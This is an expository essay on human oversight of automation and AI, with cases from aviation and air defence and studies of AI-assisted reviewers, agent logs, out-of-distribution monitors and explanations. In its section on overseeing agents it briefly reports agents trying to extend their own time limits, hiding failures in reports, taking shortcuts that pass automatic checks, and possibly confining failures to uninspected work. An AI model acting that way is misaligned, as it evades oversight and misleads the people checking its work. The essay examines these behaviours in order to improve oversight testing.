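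Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises the official French investigation. Ice made the aircraft's speed measurements inconsistent, and the autopilot, which depends on them, switched itself off. The crew received an explicit stall warning, but among so many other alerts that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The flight controls would normally have overridden such a dangerous input, but after the failure they allowed it, and the aircraft stalled.

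The crew had a little over four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, but they could have recovered the aircraft for only part of that time. They noticed at once that something was wrong, and acted, but they did not understand the situation. The time allowed for a takeover, counted from the alarm, must therefore include time to work out what the alarm means. The system was conventional automation, but a person taking over from an AI would face the same demand.

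Manufacturers sometimes assume how operators will respond instead of measuring it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which had new software called MCAS to help keep them stable, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues cite the NTSB's finding that the pilots did not react to MCAS as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. Testing the software together with ordinary crews who did not expect the fault could have exposed the difference.

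### Patriot and Aegis

Military air defence crews can have very little time to act, and people can die if they fire at the wrong target or fail to fire at a real threat. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them without human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people in two *fratricides*, or attacks on a force's own side. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of 11 Patriot launches.

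According to Breaking Defense, much of the software came from an earlier programme for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost every radar contact would be hostile. Over Iraq, the system operated among friendly aircraft, and it classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

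Waiting would have corrected the error in this case, whereas the drivers in the experiments had to act. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Operators in that position need to know how long they can safely wait, and a test can check this by including both real threats and harmless aircraft that look like threats.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army tried to give its crews more control by keeping the launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode to track threats. When a sensor fault produced a false report of an incoming missile, an officer ordered crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which automatically fired a missile that hit the F-18. The officer did not know the order would have this effect, and although the crew had time to think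 before it was given, they had almost none afterward.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including poorly suited displays, software and operating procedures. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents an operator had confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Requiring human approval did not help when crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

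Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's equivalent. Both systems can identify targets and fire automatically, and both let a person halt an attack, but the Army and Navy use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft may malfunction.

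The Navy's approach has not prevented fatal errors either. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was military and descending. This would count as a false override in a joint test, unlike the Patriot crews' failure to catch their system's errors.

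The comparison shows that similar machines can fail in opposite ways under different rules, but not which service's rules are safer. It rests on a handful of incidents in different wars, with no count of the errors each service's crews caught. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it does not show what that crew had learned. It also instructs sailors to assume a contact is hostile if time is short and the contact does not identify itself correctly, so the Navy's scepticism gives way under time pressure. A fairer comparison would give crews the same simulated contacts under each set of rules, with the same time to decide, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot at and the real threats they let through.

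A more recent case is still too poorly documented to analyse this way. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek that November, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, whose Maven targeting system US forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell what the AI contributed, what the people approving the strike could see, or how long they had to decide.

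## Checking the work of language models and agents

The maker of a driver-assistance system can list the roads and weather it was built for, but nobody can write such a list for a language model that will attempt a tax return, a diagnosis or a computer program on request. The problem is worse for *agents*, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

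A language model's mistakes also tend to read as smoothly as its correct work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct because it passed its automated tests.

Checking agents' work can also mean reading much more than their final answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it. The log is 7,230 words long and takes about half an hour to read.

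Frequent checks limit the damage an error can do before anyone sees it, but they use up attention. Suppose each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If a person checks after every 50 actions, about 40 per cent of batches will contain at least one error. If they check after every five, only about 5 per cent will, and they have to approve ten times as many batches. People miss rare targets under these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

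Approving the plan at the start is less work, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action. For example, an agent may delete the wrong folder while carrying out a sensible plan to delete last year's temporary files.

### Drawing a boundary for a general system

Testers can still define out-of-boundary cases for a general system, but only for a particular use. The simplest way is by type of task. If a company has tested an agent only on fixing bugs in Python programs, then moving a customer database is outside the boundary, even if the agent will attempt it.

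Testers can also vary the evidence available to the AI. A model may answer a question well when it can search the web or read the whole file, and badly when it cannot. Testers can ask the same questions after removing a document or an earlier part of the conversation, and see whether operators notice that the AI is now guessing.

Testers can also choose tasks by difficulty, provided they measure it. For the largest study in this section, researchers tested a model on 100 to 200 items from each candidate set of tasks and looked for sets on which it scored below 70 per cent. They rejected a set of programs with hidden backdoors because the model scored 95.8 per cent on it. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 150 items, a score of 70 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 62 to 77 per cent. Testers should use fresh items for the joint test, because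 a model that did badly on one sample partly through bad luck will do better on the next.

### The study with 416 raters

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Many items resembled the work of overseeing AI. Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Other items tested facts, reasoning and cultural knowledge.

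Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In one condition they had no help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

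| Help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Raters who saw Sonnet's candidates were about as accurate overall as unaided raters, but they were right on far fewer of the items Sonnet got wrong. Of roughly 1,370 such items, unaided raters were right on about 500, and raters who saw the candidates were right on about 280.

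The right answer was often among the candidates raters saw. On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so either its rationale persuaded them or raters and Sonnet tended towards the same wrong answer. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself, so most raters were reviewing a finished answer.

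Missing evidence can mislead both an AI and its reviewers. In one item, raters had to choose the better of two chatbot replies about the effects of music on hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unaided raters chose it. Because the earlier conversation was missing, Sonnet and Gemini both treated the film as irrelevant, and all six raters who had AI help chose the other reply.

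The comparison between conditions is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate recruitment rounds in July and August 2026 and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements on the household-robot items, against 21 and 43 in the other conditions, so a few unusually careful people could have raised the baseline. The items "the model got wrong" also come from a separate run of the model, so its advice to a particular rater may have been different. On one set of factual questions, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when they advised raters. Accuracy with Sonnet's candidates fell by 26.3 points on that set, but Sonnet got few of those questions wrong when tested alone, so they explain little of the drop in corrections.

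The researchers found two mistakes in their own data that other testers could easily repeat. First, some questions had about seven unaided answers but only three assisted ones. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so the AI's help looked worse than it was until they fixed this. Second, their software rejected 25.8 per cent of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It rejected almost none of the answers that came through Gemini's more structured form, which made Gemini's help look better than it was.

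Unaided raters had useful knowledge that the models lacked. Sonnet alone scored 65.3 per cent, slightly more than the raters, but the raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 dangerous instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. A second model, Gemini, was less useful than a person as a check on Sonnet, because its errors overlapped more with Sonnet's than people's did.

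The main difficulty was deciding whether to believe the person or the model. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the two answers did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better. The participants were online workers judging items on which models do badly. Experts might be better at resisting wrong advice, and ordinary work would contain fewer model errors.

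### Planted errors in an AI judge of teaching

Experts also missed many errors in a study of an AI that scores teaching videos. For *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

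The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, and with 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points out and 55 per cent of those that were four points out. In signal detection theory, the overall rates of 44 and 10 per cent correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a threshold of about 0.7, which means the experts could tell correct scores from wrong ones to some extent but leaned towards accepting whatever score the AI gave.

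The experts revised only 21 per cent of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17 per cent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had already recorded their own scores, and an expert who sees that the AI's score is wrong usually has no reason to change her own. Failing to act would do more harm in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless somebody objects.

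The 44 per cent catch rate could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. More than a fifth of the scores contained a planted error, and the experts had formed their own opinions first, both of which make errors easier to catch. But teaching quality is partly subjective, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other, so some may have thought a planted score was reasonable.

### Why did AI help court reviewers?

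When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can grant the plaintiff a *default judgment*, but it should first check that the plaintiff's documents meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that shows whether a case meets each of seven requirements and links each answer to the exact quotation or table in the file.

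Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the tool, with up to ten minutes for each case. They judged 88 per cent of requirements correctly without the tool and 94 per cent with it, and the tool cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

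Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer valid filings. The published rates imply that students found 67 of the 89 defects without the tool and 75 with it. False rejections fell from roughly 140 to 75. The smaller improvement, in defects found, matters more to a defendant whose wages are at stake.

The links to evidence probably helped. A student can confirm the date of a last payment in seconds from the highlighted line, but may need minutes to find it in a 55-page file. The tool saved the most time on requirements that involved this kind of search. It saved less on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and students with and without the tool missed half of the six defects of that kind. By comparison, online raters read arguments in Sonnet's rationales, and a rater deciding whether a message is deceptive often has nothing to look up.

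The tool was also wrong much less often, on about 7 per cent of requirements, whereas Sonnet was wrong on 35 per cent of its items. This could account for much of the difference between the studies. In the study of online raters, Sonnet's help raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 16.1 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same and Sonnet erred on only 7 per cent of items, the average change would be

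0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1 = +5.7 points

which is close to the court study's 5.3. The close match is partly luck, since the law students had less room to improve, but it shows that a lower error rate alone can turn a flat result into a clear gain.

The law students also relied too much on wrong advice. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but across the requirements they tended to get fewer of the cases where it was wrong right than students without the tool did. There were few of these cases, so the harm was small compared with the benefit. The study therefore does not show that citations protect people from an AI that errs often. Testers could check this by giving some reviewers the recommendations without the links, and by including more wrong recommendations for some reviewers in each group.

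Worledge and colleagues also tested the tool on the kind of case they had built it for. They wrote its instructions for these seven requirements and adjusted them using 20 cases from the same sample. A change in the law or a plaintiff with an unfamiliar style of paperwork could raise the error rate without making the citations look less convincing. A genuine quotation also doesn't rule out a contradictory date elsewhere in the file.

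### Working with a team of agents

An agent's operator has to find errors while the work is still going on. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) documents how one scientist did this during three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, at an X-ray facility in New York. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to other agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Language models then went through the logs to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

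The agents corrected many of their own and each other's mistakes. Excluding the scientist's own mistakes, the scientist caught between 8 and 18 per cent of the corrected errors in each session, while writing less than 1 per cent of the text. The scientist often caught these errors by looking at results. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent found the fault in the program. The agents also caught mistakes by the scientist, such as giving an agent the wrong data folder and a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

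These logs do not give a catch rate, because they contain no corrections for errors that nobody noticed. If the scientist caught 20 errors, the total could have been 25 or 200. The logs also cover only one scientist, who helped the team adapt the experiment while it was running. But logs record how people find errors, which a catch rate does not. Testers could plant errors in an agent's work and use the logs to trace who noticed each one, from what clue, and how many of the agent's later actions already depended on it.

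Some errors do not show in a plot or in the final answer. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly happened to be typical, the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

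A researcher in the same laboratory described a subtler risk. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from 0 and others from 1. An agent that moves data between two such languages without adjusting for the difference will attach every label to the wrong frame, but graphs of the data will still look plausible. A scientist who relies on graphs, as the one at the X-ray facility often did, could easily miss the error.

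### What overseers of agents need to see and control

Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, observe enough of its work, control how it works and intervene in time. They found that developers concentrate on intervention by adding pause buttons and requests for approval, which do not help a person who cannot tell when something has gone wrong. The overseer needs to see the few details that would reveal a serious mistake, and these depend on the task. Showing everything is probably not the solution, judging by the 7,230-word log.

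The table suggests what an operator would need for four failures that Passi and Singh or Mitchell and colleagues describe.

| Failure | What the operator needs to see | What the operator needs to control |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to extend its own time limit | Any attempt to change its limits | Limits that the agent cannot edit |
| One fly represents the whole group | The result for each fly | Authority to reject a plausible answer and order a rerun |
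| Labels are one frame out | Some labels next to their video frames | A pause before later steps use the labels |
| An agent hides a failure in its report | A record of actions that the agent did not write | A way to undo the actions |

Operators do some of their work before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers anticipate mistakes and set up their agents to avoid them, revise plans with the agents, and supply parts of the solution. A test that begins after the agent starts omits this early work. But developers can prevent only the failures they foresee, so testers should include some failures that the usual precautions would not stop.

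The instructions given to the agent also affect what a test measures. The biologists worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" to the agent, while a short one would leave it to choose the method and expose its wrong assumptions. If testers write more careful prompts than ordinary users do, operators at work will face more and different errors than operators in the test.

Building on Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually destroys the skills it requires. Their evidence includes research on earlier automation, studies of people who write or reason with AI, and programmers' own accounts of boredom and distance from their code. This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't measure how the share of errors an overseer catches changes over months. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and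 colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people overseeing an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The court study lasted four hours, too short to show whether overseers' skills decline, but Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. Repeating a test every few months with new planted errors would show whether reviewers were getting worse at catching them.

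*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring mental effort and whether people recover from the damage, as well as detection, response and time. Recovery needs its own score because an operator may correctly stop an agent that has already deleted the data. If an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible action, the operator should get no credit for noticing, and the designers should treat the late request as a fault.

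Planted errors can also become less realistic over time. Developers often use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, training may reward the agent for writing more such summaries, and an agent that can predict which parts of its work people will not inspect could confine its failures to those parts. Errors reused from an earlier version would then be easier for reviewers to catch than the ones the agent now makes.

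## Choosing and testing aids for the operator

If a joint test shows that operators catch too few errors, the developer can give them an aid, such as a warning light or better training, or change their task. An aid can make operators perform worse, so testers should run the joint test with and without it and compare catch rates and false overrides. They should score the errors that the aid flags separately from those it misses, because operators may check less carefully when the aid gives no warning.

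### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". One response is an out-of-distribution monitor, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Some unfamiliar inputs are images sent to the wrong software. According to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), software meant for images of the retina sometimes receives chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye.

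One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this score and its weaknesses. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. The monitor uses these features in four steps.

1. It records the features of all the training pictures.
2. For each class, such as cats, it calculates the average features (μ) and how much they vary, separately and together (the covariance matrix, Σ).
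3. For a new picture with features z, it calculates the squared distance from each class, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), and keeps the smallest.
4. It raises an alarm if this distance is above a threshold, which the developer might set so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass.

Suppose there are two unrelated features. Cats average 10 on one and 4 on the other, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A new picture scores 12 and 6, which is 2 above the average cat on both features. That is one standard deviation on the first feature and four on the second, so the squared distance is 1² + 4² = 17. If the features are normally distributed, 95 per cent of cats have a squared distance below 6, so the monitor raises an alarm unless the picture is close to another class.

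The weakness is that the classifier learned its features to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one, was 0.537, barely better than guessing. *PolypSAM-Open* reports an AUROC of 0.4263 for a colonoscopy model that had to recognise surgical instruments as unfamiliar, which means it tended to rate them as more familiar than real polyps.

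Other monitors use the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues object that low confidence indicates only uncertainty about which of the model's labels fits. A model trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor for cases outside the conditions the system was built for raises mostly false alarms if such cases are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are outside those conditions, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of them but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the others. The operator would then receive 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

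| | Out of boundary | Within the boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, flag cases outside the boundary, and the AI may get some of these right. If it errs on 40 per cent of those 95 cases, only 38 of the 590 alarms point to an out-of-boundary error.

A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs hides how many of a monitor's alarms would be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested a monitor on 50 brain scans and 50 unrelated images. It was 99 per cent accurate with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, so 50 of its 51 alarms were correct. If only 1 per cent of images were unfamiliar, about a third of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since one false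 alarm in 50 scans is compatible with a true rate of 10 per cent. The unrelated images were also easy to spot. The test left out harder ones, such as brain CT scans and damaged MRI images, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

AUROC also hides the problem, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes AUPRC, which accounts for the share of alarms that are real, as more informative when such inputs are rare. Testers should also report the number of alarms per shift. *CLIN-LLM*, a diagnostic system that flags cases when it is uncertain, sent about 18 per cent of its test cases for expert review. At that rate, experts would have to review about 1,800 of 10,000 cases.

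### How operators respond to alarms

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* expresses the hope that boundary alerts will act as a "cognitive speedbump" and prompt doctors to check for themselves. There is little direct evidence that they do. The most relevant test is in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Warnings on outliers brought people's forecasts 35 per cent closer to the best possible prediction. Endorsements, which marked ordinary cases as ordinary, brought them 28 per cent closer, and the two together brought them 49 per cent closer. Both still helped when a case was only just outside the range of the training data.

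Those alerts were based on whether a case's features were in the training range, so they were probably far more accurate than alerts from a monitor for medical images would be. An operator who learns that five alarms in six are false has good reason to take the next one less seriously. A monitor can also mislead the operator by endorsing a wrong answer. If the classifier and the monitor both mistook a dog for a cat, the operator would have two reasons to accept the error.

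Information about uncertainty can also make people check faster. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see how uncertain the AI was, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster review saves time if the outlines are right, but a tester also needs to know whether physicians still notice and correct the errors.

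A test of a monitor and its operator together should include a realistic mix of true and false alarms. If operators with the monitor catch 80 per cent of the errors it flags but miss more of the unflagged errors than operators without it, the monitor's value depends on how many of the errors it flags.

### Displaying the AI's reliability

Developers often tell users how accurate a system is overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors need to know how well it has done on cases like the current one. Its evidence is a non-medical study of 272 people, which *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. Online participants predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and found out after each prediction whether they were right. They had ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, of which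 the AI got 80 per cent right.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy made no significant difference. Accuracy on similar cases and confidence both helped, but only by one or two cases in 40. Both comparisons are with the group that had no AI, which the researchers recruited separately.

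People who saw either display were less likely to follow the AI's errors when the figure shown was low, but more likely to follow them when it was high. The researchers chose the eight errors so that both displays gave an appropriately low figure for four and a misleadingly high one for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw accuracy on similar cases had 45 per cent lower odds of following the AI when the figure was low and 88 per cent higher odds when it was high. With the confidence display, the odds were 39 per cent lower when the figure was low and 2.8 times as high when it was high.

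When the AI was wrong but confident, showing people its accuracy on similar cases misled them somewhat less than showing its confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant. It misled them more than showing no figure at all. These odds support a weaker claim than the one Gurney and colleagues make, which is that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable in this situation.

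Figures are likely to be misleadingly high in blind spots. Behzad and colleagues found similar cases with a decision tree, which sorts people into groups by features such as education and working hours. A tree puts every new case into some group, however unusual it is, so the figure may come from people who are unlike the new case. A safer display would show the number of similar cases and give no figure if there were too few.

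Developers can also describe an AI's weaknesses to operators in words. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), 225 people did tasks in three domains, and descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures. This aid only covers weaknesses that someone has already found.

### Explanations

An explanation could help operators recognise bad reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 pictures, of which the AI classified 10 correctly. The table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy.

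| Help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer and a language model's written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the answer and confidence, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would improve average accuracy until the AI was wrong on more than

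4.8 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 42 per cent

of cases. A trial on ordinary cases could therefore favour an explanation that does harm in a blind spot.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI advice hardly affected them. They did best with the AI's answer and confidence alone, though the difference from written explanations was not significant. But without AI the doctors named the right disease only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. But among doctors given written explanations, the share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's advice first.

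Physicians showed a similar trade-off, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). When the AI was right, their accuracy was 92.8 per cent with local explanations, which give reasons for a particular answer, and 85.3 per cent with global explanations, which describe how the AI works in general. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6 per cent with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones.

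Explanations are probably more useful when they give the operator something to check, as the links to documents did in the court study. But annotations of relevant data did not protect the nurses from misleading predictions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who used a transparent AI for quality control of sleep recordings often beat the AI on the overall counts that matter to doctors, but usually not at identifying individual events, and some accepted its false positives.

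### Behavioural nudges

A nudge changes how people make a decision without restricting their choice. Some nudges add friction, for example by asking users to reflect before they accept an answer. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that such prompts assume users know when a question is beyond their competence. Friction may fail for other reasons, as in the heart-sound experiment, where having participants judge first did not help.

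Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge that gives physicians more information. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from other families.

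The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases, but the result combines them with the rest. The result also doesn't show how much the benchmark score and the traffic light each contributed, though the income study suggests that the traffic light contributed most of the gain.

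The trial may overstate how well the light would work in practice. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Real errors are more likely to overlap, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. If all four models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could be green for a wrong answer. Testers should therefore count how often the light is green on errors the AI has actually made.

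### Practice with AI failures

Operators who have seen an AI fail may check it more carefully than those who have only been told it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met failures of the aid during training later looked at more of the information they needed to verify its advice. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

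More recent results are mixed. DeGuzman's drivers took over sooner when the failure was one they had learned to recognise. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) taught people rules, derived from data, about when to rely on an AI. On exam-style questions, people working with the AI got about 75 per cent right with or without the teaching. In a task with road images, repeating the advice on each image after the teaching did not improve accuracy, but it raised the time per decision from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds.

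The main doubt is whether practice on one kind of AI failure helps operators catch another. Testers can train one group on tumours that the AI misses behind the collarbone, then test them on errors caused by an unfamiliar scanner. A second group should get the same amount of training without any AI failures. If the first group catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs, and is no better at telling the two apart, the practice has only made them more suspicious. Repeating the test after six months of reliable service would show whether the effect lasts.

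### Deciding in advance where the AI may act

A developer can restrict the cases that the AI handles instead of helping people check each output. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, by Lai and colleagues, tested this with 240 online workers who acted as moderators of internet comments. They chose keywords, and the AI could report a comment as abusive only if it contained one of them. Before choosing, participants could search for a word and see how the AI had labelled the comments containing it. Some worked on Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the AI's training data, and others on Reddit comments, which were not.

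On both sites, the rules raised precision (the share of reported comments that were abusive) above that of the AI alone. A comparison group chose keywords without AI, and their rules reported every comment that contained one. The AI with rules did better than this simpler method on Wikipedia but not on Reddit. On Reddit, people who also saw a list of the words the AI relied on most did worse than the comparison group, perhaps because the list led them to choose a common swear word that Reddit users often write without malice.

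Relying on the AI's confidence would not have solved the problem. When the AI reported only comments with a confidence of at least 93 per cent, its precision on Reddit was still only 58 per cent.

The AI's confidence is a popular basis for dividing work between it and people. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send uncertain cases to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added little, partly because they made less effort when the AI seemed confident. This policy suits conditions like those in the experiment, but in a blind spot the AI is confident and wrong, so no person would see the case.

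A rule that lists where the AI may act, as the keywords do, is safer in one respect, because any case it does not mention goes to a person or gets no action. Its users need to know where the AI works, which they can test, but they do not need to know everywhere it fails. The rule does not remove blind spots within the permitted conditions, so testers should measure the AI's error rate on new cases there. They should also measure the share of all cases the rule leaves for people, who may not have time for them.

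### A safe fallback state

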